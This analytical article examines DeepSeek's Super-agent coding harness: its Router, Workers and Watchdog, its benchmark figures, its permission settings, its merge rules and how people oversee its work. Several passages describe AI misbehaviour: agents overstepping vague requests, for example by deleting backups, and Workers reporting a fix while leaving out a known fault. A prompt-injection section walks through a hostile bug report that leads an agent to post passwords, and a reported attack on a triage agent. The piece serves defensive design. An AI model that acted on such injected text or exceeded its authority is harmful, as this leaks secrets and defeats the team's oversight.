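The coverage is less clear about what happens when the user's own computer is off. 钱 and colleagues write that tasks can continue while it is offline. 爱范儿 says in a heading that the AI can keep working after a shutdown, but explains below it that the affected tasks can resume once the device is back online. This explanation fits the design better, because a Worker that has to run the export tests on the laptop must wait for it. In the meantime, the Router can still answer questions, and Workers can continue with anything that does not need the laptop. A team that wants repairs to continue overnight would need to keep the code and tools on a machine that stays on.

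### The Watchdog

An agent can also stop making progress while every machine is working normally. For example, the export Worker might change a line, run the test, see it fail, undo the change and then make the same change again. An ordinary monitor would not detect this because it checks only whether the program is running.

DeepSeek's Watchdog monitors the work itself. According to 爱范儿, it can recognise a useless loop of this kind and tries to fix the problem. 字母榜 adds that it checks whether the work has gone in the wrong direction. Watchdog has to be a separate process because a crashed program cannot restart itself, and a session stuck in a loop has a context full of failed attempts, which may lead the model to repeat them.

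With the Watchdog, people would no longer have to keep checking for stalls. Some of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed failed to notice stalled agents.

Some of the Watchdog's checks are harder than others. Simple code can detect that a Worker has made the same tool call ten times. Detecting that a Worker is doing the wrong thing requires some understanding of what the team wanted, so it probably needs a language model, which could misjudge. In the export example, a Worker that was disabling the button would have seemed to be making good progress. Only the reviewer's comment showed that the team wanted something else.

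### Which parts are in the public prototype

The public prototype lacks some of these designs, though 字母榜 does not say which. The table separates what accounts of the prototype confirm from what a team should look for in the code before relying on it.

| Part of the design | In the article | In the public prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Events as input | Chat, GitHub, email, calendar and test results | One GitHub repository, and Feishu if the team connects it |
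| Filtering | Code first, then a language model | The host enforces the lists, and the agent assesses unaddressed messages |
| A separate session for each task | Yes | Yes |
| Unrequested bug fixes | Yes, and DeepSeek's internal agent makes them | Only after the team switches to automatic acceptance |
| Background execution | Yes | Available in DeepSeek Harness, but off by default |
| Batching, subscriptions and chained recall | Yes | Unconfirmed |
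| Loop in the cloud with a daemon on the user's computer | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Watchdog | Yes | Unconfirmed |

With its default settings, the prototype would only record the export bug, without carrying it through to a pull request. Pogorelec reports that it also only records a follow-up from someone who is not on its list, so a comment from such a reviewer at the last step would not change the fix.

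The prototype also handles failure differently on requested work. According to 字母榜, its manual tells the agent to keep quiet while it works and to speak again when it has a usable result, needs a decision or cannot complete the task. If a developer asks it to fix the export button and it fails, it should therefore tell the developer. The rule to stay silent after a failed attempt applies to bugs that nobody asked the agent to fix.

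## What DeepSeek measured

The Harness team tested the design in a simulated workplace. According to 爱范儿, each run gave the agent about 300 messages that imitated a group chat and automated test results from GitHub. About 20 were real requests for work. Some of the rest must have been follow-ups to tasks already under way, because sending such messages straight to Workers affected the results. The team ran Super-agent and a more conventional setup, a single session with a tool for starting subagents, five times each.

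钱 and colleagues leave the models and prompts out of their summary of the experiments, but readers who want to compare results can look for them in section 7 of the article. 雷峰网 went through the prototype's source code module by module and found both layers, both filters and direct delivery to Workers, but no code for running the experiments. The cloud loop and the Watchdog that uses a model to judge progress are also missing. To repeat the test, an outsider would therefore have to write a new stream of messages, and could test only part of the design.

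### Completion times

Super-agent completed half of the requests within 12.4 minutes and 95% of them within 15.7 minutes. The single session took 29.5 minutes to complete 95%, so Super-agent's 95th-percentile time was 47% lower.

钱 and colleagues give no median for the single session, which makes the gain for a typical request hard to judge. If 20 equal requests arrived together and one session handled them in turn, with the nineteenth ready after 29.5 minutes, each would take about a minute and a half. The first would be ready in under two minutes, and the middle ones after about 16. Super-agent's median would then be only modestly better, and the single session might even finish the first few requests sooner. The requests in DeepSeek's test probably arrived over time and varied in size, so 16 minutes is not an estimate of the missing median. Still, parallel work helps most with requests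 at the back of a queue, and those are the ones that determine the 95th percentile.

Super-agent's own two figures are only 3.3 minutes apart, which suggests that few requests got stuck behind others. For colleagues waiting for a fix, that predictability may matter as much as the speed.

Each setup had only about 100 requests, from five runs of about 20, so the slowest 5% are about five requests, which could all come from one bad run. The gap of nearly 14 minutes is probably too large to be due to chance, but its size might well differ in another five runs.

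### A baseline that never delegated

In all five runs, the model in the single session never started a subagent, so the conventional setup handled every request in that one session.

钱 and colleagues got this result with a neutral prompt, presumably one that neither encouraged nor discouraged delegation. That makes it a fair test of default behavior, since many users give an agent a tool without saying when to use it. DeepSeek's result suggests that a model may ignore the tool even with 20 jobs waiting.

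The comparison is a weaker test of the architecture. The Router is told to hand out work and do none of it, but the single session had no such instruction. Because the setups differed in instructions as well as software, the 47% cannot all count as a gain from the software.

A better baseline would add one line to the prompt telling the session to start a subagent for every separate request. The word "neutral" suggests that DeepSeek may have tried such a prompt, but Qian and colleagues report no result for one. That result would be the most useful number in the experiment. A session told to delegate everything would also closely resemble the prompt-restricted agent team that the article counts as a two-layer design.

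If such a session matched Super-agent's times, DeepSeek would be right about the two layers, but users could get most of the speed by editing a prompt. Direct delivery and batching would then be worth having only if they saved tokens or prevented mistakes. The session might instead stay slow, because an ordinary ReAct loop may have to wait for each subagent to finish before starting the next. In that case, the surrounding software would account for much more of Super-agent's speed.

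The comparison is also only between software systems. It doesn't include developers who manage three to five sessions by hand, which is the practice DeepSeek complains about. Those developers can already work on several requests at once, so Super-agent has to beat their results.

### What direct delivery and batching contribute

The team also tested two parts of the design separately. To test direct delivery, it removed the mechanism and had the Router handle the follow-up messages that would otherwise have gone straight to subscribed Workers. The Router then made about 30% more decisions, and the number of cached tokens read rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million. These increases resulted from removing direct delivery, although 钱 and colleagues present them as a drawback of Super-agent's efficiency.

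A session of 300 messages can reach 23 million cached tokens because each model call repeats the earlier conversation, and those tokens count again every time. For example, a session with 100,000 tokens of history reaches 23 million after about 230 calls. The provider can store its calculations for the repeated text and reuse them, usually at a much lower price than for new text.

Cached tokens rose 37%, slightly more than decisions did. If both figures refer to the Router alone, it read only about 5% more per decision, and nearly all of the extra reading came from making more decisions. The test therefore isolates how much work direct delivery saves the Router. Neither figure measures completion time, so they don't show how much sooner anyone got a result.

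The batching test isolates the effect of handling several events in one model call. 李 reports that the model time per decision fell from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. The 1.6 seconds is an average share of a longer call, so people in the chat would wait longer than that for answers. For example, if a call took 5.6 seconds plus 0.8 for each event, one event would take 6.4 seconds. Seven together would take 11.2 seconds, or 1.6 each, but all seven senders would wait the full 11.2.

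Batching still matters a great deal for a design with one Router. If each of the 300 messages needed its own decision, the Router would need 32 minutes at 6.4 seconds per decision, or 8 minutes at 1.6 seconds. The single session completed 95% of its requests in less than 32 minutes. Filters and direct delivery reduce the number of decisions, so the real totals would be lower, but a Router without batching could easily have cancelled out the benefit of parallel Workers.

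李's summary reports the saving without an error rate. Accuracy limits how large a batch can be, so a fair test would also measure how often the Router misrouted work as the batches grew.

### The cost in tokens

钱 and colleagues don't report enough to show how many extra tokens Super-agent uses. The 23.23 million figure covers only tokens read from cache, and they give neither a matching figure for the single session nor a total for either setup.

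Splitting the work into separate sessions may not cost more, because it saves a lot of rereading. Suppose 20 requests take ten model calls each, and every call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. If one session handles them all, its history grows to 400,000 tokens and the model reads about 40 million tokens in total, unless the harness shortens the history first. With 20 separate sessions, each history stays at or below 20,000 tokens and the total read is about 2 million.

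Super-agent also uses tokens in ways that offset this saving. The Router reads a large share of the events, each Worker has to explore the same code, and abandoned repairs use tokens without producing anything. DeepSeek acknowledges that many sessions use more tokens, which implies that the extra use outweighs the saving in those sessions. The 3.1-fold cost in the ProgramBench experiments doesn't indicate how large the difference is, because those agents were dividing up one task.

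The only cost figure from outside DeepSeek comes from 雷峰网, which paid 3.99 yuan for model calls in its trial. 雷峰网 used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the Workers and the lighter V4.1-Flash for the Router. The trial repository had only six modules and 12 tests. A large codebase would cost more because each Worker would have more to read.

Whether the extra tokens are worth buying depends on how much human time Super-agent saves. At $60 an hour, a developer costs $1 a minute. If Super-agent removed two minutes of coordination from each of 20 requests, a team could spend up to $40 more on tokens without losing money. The team can't tell from DeepSeek's experiment whether Super-agent saves two minutes per request or none.

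### Anthropic's case for a single agent

Anthropic published an article on building agents a few days before DeepSeek's release. According to 字母榜, the article found that one agent was more efficient than many subagents. 字母榜 does not describe the tasks or measurements behind this finding, so its account gives little basis for judging how strong Anthropic's evidence is.

The reply that the Router does not split single tasks answers most of the objection. A team could accept both positions by giving each task to a single agent and running many tasks in parallel. "Efficient" can also refer to either tokens or time, since one agent may use fewer tokens on each task but take longer to finish 20 of them.

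字母榜 exaggerates, though, when it calls a Router and a lead agent completely different. DeepSeek describes a difference of emphasis, and a Router can misjudge which tasks are separate. For example, if two bug reports have the same cause but the Router treats them as unrelated, it has accidentally split one task, and the Workers face the coordination problem the Router was supposed to avoid.

### Attention, missed requests and code quality

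The experiment did not assess code quality. 李 points out that it also used a synthetic load and a simplified environment, and concludes that the results show it is feasible for software to take over the scheduling of sessions. The published figures show only that the scheduling was efficient.

钱 and colleagues and 李 report minutes to completion, Router decisions, tokens and model time, all of which describe the machines. They don't report human attention, which the design is mainly meant to save. A simulated workplace has no real colleagues whose time they could measure. Completion time is a poor substitute, because an agent that finishes in 12 minutes after asking five questions takes more attention than one that needs half an hour and asks none.

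The reported results also leave out mistakes in choosing work, which matter a lot when most messages are not requests. Suppose the filters classify 95% of messages correctly. They would find 19 of the 20 requests but also classify 14 of the other 280 messages as requests, so 14 of the 33 jobs started would be unwanted. The Workers might abandon many of these quietly, but any that became pull requests would need a reviewer.

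Missed requests are harder to notice, as 雷峰网 found in its trial, first published on 11 November. The tester posted five bug reports within six seconds and mentioned the agent in each. Three minutes later, no Worker had started and there was no error message. The prototype checks GitHub every 60 seconds and accepts only reports created since the previous check began, but GitHub's notifications arrived 22 seconds late. By then the reports were too old, so the prototype skipped them. 雷峰网 estimates that the prototype would miss about a third of reports posted at random times in this way. One user published a patch on 3 November that looks back an extra five minutes and removes duplicates, but 雷峰网 found no official response from DeepSeek.

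The second attempt went much better. The tester added a comment under each report just after a check, and five Workers ran at the same time. All five fixes were ready 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment. The fixes passed every acceptance test, none of which the Workers had seen, and didn't break any existing tests. This is some evidence of quality, but only from five small bugs that the tester had planted in separate files.

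A log of completion times would include the 3 minutes and 38 seconds but leave out what the tester did before that. The tester had waited, looked at the control panel, searched the source code for the cause and written five more comments, which is the kind of work Super-agent is supposed to save people.

### A trial that would measure attention

A better trial would compare three ways of handling the same kind of requests: developers running several sessions by hand, one session with instructions to delegate, and Super-agent. All three should use the same models for the coding work. Each developer should try the three setups in a different order, because they will learn the repository as they go. The requests could come from the team's history, mixed with the ordinary chat that surrounded them.

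| What to record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Coordination | Minutes people spend assigning work, switching, passing on information and checking progress |
| Review and repair | Minutes they spend judging results, including those they reject, and correcting faults after merging |
| Interruptions | Questions and notifications that reach a person |
| Missed requests | Requests that nobody and nothing picked up |
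| Unwanted work | Jobs the agent started that the team did not want |
| Quality | Hidden acceptance tests, and faults that appear in the following month |
| Cost | Money spent on model calls, including abandoned attempts |

Quality belongs on the list because a harness can change whether a task succeeds. *A 20-Point Gap on the Same Model* (2026) describes a test in which Composio, a company that connects agents to business software, ran one DeepSeek model in eight harnesses. The model solved 20 of 30 tasks in one harness and 14 in another. With so few tasks, some of that gap could be luck. A trial would need about 90 requests for each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

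The main result should be the minutes of attention per accepted change, including time spent on rejected work and later repairs. Suppose developers running their own sessions spend 60 minutes and accept 15 changes, which is 4 minutes each. Super-agent then produces 20 pull requests that take 2 minutes each to review. The developers accept 12 and later spend 10 minutes repairing two of them, for a total of 50 minutes, or about 4.2 minutes per accepted change. Super-agent would have produced more pull requests and taken less of the developers' time in total, but each accepted change would have required slightly more attention.

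## Deciding who and what can start work

In the last example, the developers rejected eight of Super-agent's 20 pull requests. A team can prevent some of that waste by deciding in advance who may give the agent work and which messages it may act on unasked. The public prototype has four settings for this: a list of allowed users, the chats and repositories where anyone may ask for work, written rules for unrequested work, and a mode that sets whether the agent may accept unrequested work at all.

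According to 字母榜, DeepSeek thinks every setting takes attention, just as a message or notification does, and that any setting that doesn't provide enough value should be removed. These four settings are probably worth the attention, because a mistake in one of them affects every later message.

### The list of allowed users

A new team first lists the people who may give the agent work. When one of them mentions the agent, the host, the ordinary program that runs it, finds their account on the list and lets the request through. Pogorelec reports that explicit requests work in every mode. A team could therefore fill in the list, leave the other settings unchanged, and still get a separate session for each task without ever receiving a fix nobody asked for.

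A list of names doesn't limit what the people on it can request, so an intern who wants the login page rewritten passes the same check as a lead developer who wants a spelling mistake fixed. The host also identifies accounts rather than the people using them, so anyone who takes over a listed account gets its permissions, and a former employee keeps theirs until somebody removes the account from the list.

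Starting with a short list makes sense. People who are not on it can ask a listed colleague to mention the agent for them, though that takes up two people's time. Anyone who often has to ask is a good candidate for the list.

### Opening a chat or a repository

Adding names one by one becomes tedious in a large team. The alternative is to open a scope, meaning a particular chat or part of GitHub, which lets anyone in it request work by mentioning the agent.

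This gives control to whoever manages the membership. That makes little difference in a private chat of 12 developers, but in a chat that includes contractors or customers, adding a member also lets that person use the team's tokens. Public repositories need the most care. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually comment on one, so a team that lets anyone start work there should assume that this includes strangers.

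Opening a scope also doesn't add reviewers. Suppose a team opens a company chat with 200 members, and one in ten of them makes a request each day. If every request leads to a pull request that takes 2 minutes to review, the same few developers have 40 more minutes of reviewing a day. The people making the requests may not notice, because asking now takes them almost no effort.

Even in an open scope, people have to mention the agent. A complaint that doesn't mention it is still an implicit request, which the other two settings cover.

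### Written rules as standing permission

Deccan Chronicle repeats Bloomberg's phrase "without being summoned", which seems to conflict with the philosophy document that Constantin cites. Under that document, the agent needs a request or a team's rule to start work.

Both can be true, because someone other than the sender can give permission before the message is sent. A colleague who complains about the export button has not summoned the agent, but the team may have written a rule weeks earlier that lets the agent investigate such complaints. Hospitals use standing orders similarly. A nurse can give a vaccine without calling a doctor each time because a doctor has already signed an order that describes which patients may have it.

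When an agent starts work under a rule that gives it standing permission, rather than at a developer's request, there may be no obvious person to answer questions about the work. The colleague whose complaint prompted it may not know that the agent was listening, and the rule's author may be on holiday. Each rule should therefore have a named owner who can explain what it was for.

The wording matters as well. A team might begin with "Fix bugs that people report in the feedback chat." That leaves a lot open. A slow export might or might not count as a bug, and the rule gives no hint whether the agent may replace a software library to speed it up. A narrower version would be:

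*When somebody in the feedback chat reports a crash, try to reproduce it in the test environment. If you confirm it and can fix it within the module that crashed, open a pull request. Otherwise do nothing.*

This version limits the kind of report, the place where the agent may experiment and the size of the change. Its last sentence covers doubtful cases. It will miss some useful work, because a report with wrong totals is not a crash. The team can add wrong totals later if people often complain about them.

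字母榜 compares the agent to a new employee, who has to show a plan before starting and gets more freedom after proving reliable. On this view, the team should also decide in advance which results need approval and which operations require the agent to stop and ask.

### Reading the records before switching to automatic

In the prototype's default mode, the agent only records the implicit requests it would have accepted, so a written rule does not start any work. Pogorelec counts messages from bots, unaddressed messages, and follow-ups from people who are not on the list as implicit requests. A team that wants the behavior in the headlines therefore has to write a rule and then switch to automatic mode.

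Pogorelec doesn't say how many records a team should read before it switches, but there is a rough statistical guide. If a team reads *n* records and finds no unwanted work, it can be about 95% confident that the true share of unwanted work is below 3/*n*. That limit is 10% after 30 clean records and about 3% after 100. At five records a day, reading 100 would take four working weeks.

This assumes that future messages will resemble the recorded ones. If the team changes a rule, it should start counting again, because the old records show how the agent applied the old wording.

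A list of requests the agent would have accepted can be used to find unwanted work, but not the bug reports it missed. To find those, somebody could mark the messages in one day's chat that deserved action and compare them with the list. Neither check measures the quality of the agent's fixes, since it doesn't write any in this mode.

People reading a long list of sensible decisions get bored and careless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who refuses only about one request in 14 will come to expect the next one to be fine. A team can test its readers by slipping a few obviously bad decisions into the list and counting how many they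 catch.

### Three messages in one chat

Suppose a team has connected a Feishu chat to the prototype without opening it to everyone, and has adopted the narrower crash rule. Three messages arrive. First, an allowed user mentions the agent and asks it to fix the export button. Next, a colleague who isn't an allowed user writes that the export has crashed again, without mentioning the agent. Then a bot posts a document that includes a request to give the agent access to a second repository.

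| Message | Default mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed user mentions the agent | Work starts | Work starts |
| Unlisted colleague complains of a crash | The agent records the complaint if it would have accepted it, and no work starts | Work starts if the agent judges that the crash rule covers the complaint |
| Bot posts a document with a request for wider access | Access stays the same, and no work starts | Access stays the same, and work starts only if the document also contains something the crash rule covers |

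The default column follows Pogorelec's description. The automatic column adds the philosophy document's condition that unrequested work needs a rule, so if the team switched to automatic mode without writing any rules, the colleague's complaint should still not start any work.

Small changes to the example would alter the outcome. If the team had opened the chat, the colleague could have mentioned the agent and made an explicit request, which should start work in either mode. If the colleague had instead complained that the export was slow, the crash rule would not cover the complaint, though a model might treat a very slow export as a crash.

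The bot's document doesn't widen the agent's access in either mode. Pogorelec explains that no message, comment or quoted document can expand what the agent is allowed to do, because the host enforces the lists and rules. To add the second repository, somebody would have to change the agent's settings.

The document could still affect work the agent is already allowed to do. Suppose it also contains a genuine crash report, followed by advice to fix the crash by turning off the login check. The crash rule covers the report, the Worker already has access to the code, and nothing in the host's lists concerns login checks.

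### What the host enforces and what the model decides

The host's checks are simple comparisons. For example, it checks whether an account is on the list, and the wording of a message can't affect the result. Other decisions depend on what a message means, and the prototype makes those with a language model that follows a prompt.

| Question | Who or what decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
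| Is this account on the list? | Host | Somebody has stolen the account, or the list is out of date |
| Is this chat or repository open? | Host | More people can get in than the team realises |
| Does this message fit a written rule? | Model | The model misreads it, or an attacker has worded it to fit |
| What does the task require? | Model | The model guesses, or follows instructions in something it reads |

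Written rules depend on both the host and the model. The host can prevent a message from adding or changing a rule, but it can't determine whether "Export is driving me mad today" reports a crash. The model interprets the message, so the limit is only as reliable as the model's reading of the rule.

The difference matters most when an attacker keeps trying. If the model rejects 99% of the messages an attacker writes to fit a rule, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Sending more messages does not get an attacker onto the host's list.

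Claude Code's auto mode also uses models to grant permission, but it checks actions, whereas the prototype's four settings check requests. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, decide instead. The prototype checks a request before the Worker starts, so it can't catch anything the Worker reads afterward. A team that runs the prototype on sensitive code would want some control over actions as well.

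### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and can confuse the two. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing instructions where a model will read them. In *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, Stevens (2026) describes how such instructions reach an agent indirectly, through tickets, documents and database query results.

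The list of allowed users gives only partial protection. For example, a stranger could report the export crash accurately on GitHub but end with a request to post the program's settings file, which contains passwords, so that "we can compare versions". An allowed user who reads only the first half might then ask the agent to fix the bug. The host would correctly find that user on its list, and a Worker would open the report. If the model treated the last line as part of the job, it would post the passwords on a public page.

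Nobody on the team broke a rule, and the host correctly checked who had started the work, but a different person's words then steered that work. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a user with no access to a company's billing file got a compiler to overwrite it by giving the file's name as the place to save some output. The compiler had permission to write there, and the system never checked on whose behalf it was writing.

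The blog Hyrax reports that in August 2026 the security company Pillar Security showed the same weakness in a coding agent. Malicious instructions in a pull request could redirect this triage agent, which sorts incoming reports and proposals. The agent had the repository access of a collaborator, so anyone able to submit a pull request could try to use powers that the project gives only to people it trusts. The finding shows that the attack can work, but not how often attackers succeed. The resemblance to Super-agent is uncomfortable because Super-agent's whole job is to read what other people post and then act on a repository.

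Hyrax goes further and argues that DeepSeek's policy documentation for DeepSeek Harness presents equivalent behavior as a feature. That is one blog's interpretation, and it concerns the harness underneath the prototype, while Pogorelec describes checks in the prototype's host. Both accounts can be right, because the host may block changes that would widen the agent's permissions while the harness still lets the model act on hostile text within them. Teams should read the policy before they connect the agent to anything strangers can write to.

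In default mode, the agent records follow-ups from people who are not on the list but doesn't act on them, so a stranger can't redirect a task under way just by adding a comment. Automatic mode may let some of those follow-ups through, so switching to it can let outsiders influence existing work as well as letting the agent start new work. Even in default mode, the Worker can still read the original report.

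A month of clean records doesn't show that the agent can resist attacks, because the records only cover how it handles colleagues who are not trying to fool it. An attacker would write something quite different, and would probably wait until the agent could act on it.

Some protection has to come from outside the model. Stevens advises building for the case where the trick works on the model, and one proposed measure is to record the decision on each request. For the stranger's bug report, a useful record would include the name of the user who asked for the fix, the text the Worker read and the actions it took next. An investigator could then find the line that caused the leak, but the passwords would already be public.

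To prevent the leak, the team has to limit what a Worker can reach. It can keep real passwords out of the test environment, give the agent's account access to only one repository, and block connections to websites the work doesn't need. These limits hold even if the model acts on a hostile message. Reviewers can stop bad code from being merged, but a Worker could leak a password long before it opens a pull request.

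Such limits also need human attention. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so that they can't do damage, as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A team whose agent works on one repository with a stable set of tools might configure the sandbox once and rarely change it. A sandbox for a personal assistant connected to mail, calendars and a dozen websites would need far more upkeep.

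### Vague requests from people who mean well

An agent can also overstep when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures "action-boundary violations", in which an agent goes beyond what it is allowed to do. The paper studies vague instructions in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. DevOps agents run commands, change repositories and operate live systems, so a wrong guess can cause severe damage.

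Ji and colleagues object that existing tests of agents mostly reward finishing the task. Suppose somebody asks an agent to free space on a full server, and it deletes last year's backups. A test that checks only the free space would count this as a success. An agent could therefore do very well on such tests while regularly exceeding its authority. The same objection applies to DeepSeek's experiment, since the published results don't show whether the agent stayed within what people had asked for.

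The title gives their diagnosis that the agents are guessing. When an instruction leaves something out, the agent has to fill the gap, stop or ask. Filling the gap is usually the quickest way to finish.

Chat messages leave out even more context than instructions do. Someone who writes a ticket for an agent knows that the agent will act on the text. A colleague who writes "Can we get rid of those old test accounts?" in a chat is talking to other colleagues, who know which accounts are meant and that the sales team still uses two of them for demonstrations. They can usually tell whether the message is a request, a suggestion for next week's meeting or just a complaint, and they ask if they can't.

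None of the host's checks provides the missing information about which accounts to delete. The colleague may be on the list and may even have mentioned the agent, but that only makes the request valid in every mode.

Clear rules supply some of it in advance. The crash rule above never permits deleting anything, so in automatic mode an unaddressed remark about test accounts should not start any work. For explicit requests, a team could add a limit based on the type of action. 字母榜 reports that Claude Duet, Anthropic's assistant for mail and calendars, may read, draft and prepare on its own, but must wait for approval before sending a message, paying, signing a document or deleting anything. These actions are all hard to undo. A software team's list might include deleting data, changing who has access and releasing a new version to customers.

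For everything else, the agent has to decide whether to ask or guess. If answering a question takes a developer 1 minute and undoing a wrong guess takes 30, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is more than one in 30. With a casual message, the chance will often be higher than that. An agent that followed this rule would therefore ask many questions, which is a drawback in a product meant to take as little attention as possible.

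The prototype's manual allows the agent to speak up when it needs a decision, but a model told to keep quiet may ask too rarely. Suppose 20 vague requests a day each need a 1-minute answer. Telling the agent to guess would save those 20 minutes, but a single wrong guess that takes 30 minutes to undo would lose more time than that. The team would do better to find the questions that recur and put the answers in the written rules. If 15 of the 20 concern the same few points, such as which test accounts are still in use, that would leave 5 minutes of questions a day.

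## Checking work in progress and finished work

A team that has reduced the time it spends answering the agent's questions to 5 minutes a day will rarely hear from it. DeepSeek intends this, but developers still have to notice when a task is going wrong and judge the finished code. How well they do so depends on what the agent shows and records, and on how much of that they read.

### What people see by default

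Someone who asks for work in a chat or on GitHub gets the answer in the same thread, often with a link to a pull request. Constantin reports that a web panel also lists anything that needs a human. The thread can stay silent until a Worker finishes its task.

字母榜 objects to agents that turn 20 chat messages into 20 notifications for somebody to confirm one by one. A good agent would do most of the work first and leave the person only the decision that nobody else can make. In practice, it would ask one specific question at a time. A developer can answer "Should an empty export give users a file with headings, or no file?" in seconds, but would have to go back to the code to answer "What should happen with exports?"

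However, a narrow question can leave out an option. If the Worker has considered only those two answers, the developer may not think of an error message that tells users why the export is empty.

Users don't see much of the work, including abandoned repairs and the Workers' reasoning and tool calls. According to 李, Workers pass only their key conclusions to the Router, which uses them for its replies and the agent's overall memory. Information can therefore be lost when a Worker reports to the Router and when the Router replies to the user.

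When the Worker looks into the crash in the export button, it finds that it could correct the function that writes files, which other parts of the program also use, or just add a check to the button. It adds the check because that is quicker, and reports that it has fixed the crash. The Router posts a link, and the reviewer sees a sensible three-line change. Neither the reply nor the pull request mentions the faulty function, which will crash the next feature that uses it.

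The omission can persist in the Router's memory. If that memory contains only "export crash fixed", the Router may repeat this a month later when somebody asks whether empty files are safe. The Router can use the identifiers that link messages, Threads and sessions to find the details, but nobody who sees only the short answer has a reason to look for them.

The architecture would allow the system to report more than it does. In an article reprinted by Eastmoney, the Harness team says that once users no longer manage sessions, what to show them becomes a separate product question. A team could, for example, have Workers add two lines to every pull request, one on what they did not test and one on the alternatives they rejected. Reviewers could read these in a few seconds, and the change wouldn't affect anyone else.

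### Records to consult later

An agent can keep a full record of its work in a log without interrupting people in the chat. Published accounts of the prototype describe only one log, a list of the unrequested jobs the prototype would have accepted. This list doesn't help explain a finished change, so a team needs other records for that.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What did somebody ask for? | The original chat or GitHub thread |
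| What changed in the code, and who merged it? | The pull request on GitHub |
| What did the Worker read, run and reject? | The Worker's session |
| Why did this task go to this Worker? | The Router's session |
| Which repairs did the agent abandon? | The sessions of Workers that never opened a pull request |

GitHub keeps its part of the record whichever agent a team uses. 爱范儿 reports that a database stores the sessions in the full design, but the prototype may not keep them for as long as a team needs. The team can test this by giving the prototype a small task, waiting a week and trying to reconstruct what happened. If the team cannot tell which commands the Worker ran, it will need to record them itself.

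The commands are better evidence than the model's written reasoning, because the harness runs them and can record them without relying on the model's explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

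Abandoned repairs are also worth recording. One failed attempt to reproduce a crash means little, but five in a month, after reports from five different users, suggest a real fault that the test environment cannot reproduce. Because the agent does not report these failed attempts, colleagues are unlikely to notice the pattern. A weekly list of them would take a few minutes to read and would also show how much the team spends on attempts that produce no repair.

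### Who merges and who is accountable

By default, people merge the prototype's changes. A prompt called "Delivery requirements" controls whether the agent may use auto-merge, a GitHub feature that merges a pull request once it has the required approvals and passes the required tests. Pogorelec explains that by default the agent does not use auto-merge with its own account, because GitHub records each merge under the account that switched the feature on. If the agent used its own account, the code's history would show it accepting its own work.

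A team can use the prompt to name another account for merging. If it names a developer's account, GitHub will credit that developer with merging changes they may never have opened. A shared account such as "merge-bot" shows that the merge was automated, but the team must then also name a person who answers for it. Alternatively, developers can turn on auto-merge by hand after reading each pull request. This takes one click, and GitHub then names the person who made the decision.

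The host adds no merge logic of its own, so within the prototype only the prompt stops the agent from merging, and a model can misread a prompt. On GitHub, an administrator can set firmer limits by restricting who may merge into the main version and requiring a person's approval.

An administrator can set GitHub to cancel earlier approvals whenever the code changes, which matters especially when an agent keeps responding to comments. Suppose a developer approves a pull request at 10:00 and turns on auto-merge while the tests are still running. At 10:05 a colleague asks in a comment for a small improvement, and the Worker adds it two minutes later. Without that setting, if the new version passes its tests, GitHub could merge code that nobody has read.

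A similar gap exists when the same person requests and approves a change. Many teams require a second person to approve every change, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. But if the agent has its own account, GitHub treats the agent as the author, so the developer who asked for the work can approve it alone. GitHub closes this gap for its own coding agent, Copilot, by not counting the requester's approval. Teams that use the prototype need to set the same rule themselves.

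When a merged change causes damage, the person who asked for it, the owner of the written rule and the person who merged it may each blame the others. A team can avoid this by agreeing that whoever merges a change is as responsible for it as if they had written it. That is fair only if the person had enough time and information to judge the change. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, as can happen to a developer who has to approve 60 pull requests in a morning.

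### The case for fewer interruptions

Frequent permission requests do not guarantee that people think about their answers, and Claude Code users pay less attention to such requests over time. An agent that asked for permission at every step would get many approvals but not necessarily much oversight.

Removing harmless permission requests makes the remaining ones more worth reading. Anthropic reports in *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025) that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use. Suppose a developer used to get 100 requests and refuse 7 of them. If a sandbox makes 84 harmless requests unnecessary, the developer refuses 7 of the remaining 16, and is unlikely to approve by habit when almost half the requests need refusing.

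Experiments on visual search support this. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat as airport staff check X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reading code is a different task, but a developer who rarely finds anything wrong may also stop looking carefully.

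This helps DeepSeek's approach to questions but hurts the review of finished code. As models improve, faulty pull requests become rarer, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 good ones may be more likely to miss the next bad one. The total number of missed faults can still fall, because there are fewer to miss.

Agents can also be reasonably good at choosing when to ask. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that people can learn about many of the difficult steps without watching every step. However, it doesn't show that Claude Code asked the right questions, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to stop and ask.

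### What people lose when they stop following the work

The same Anthropic data complicate the case for an agent that works silently. New Claude Code users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

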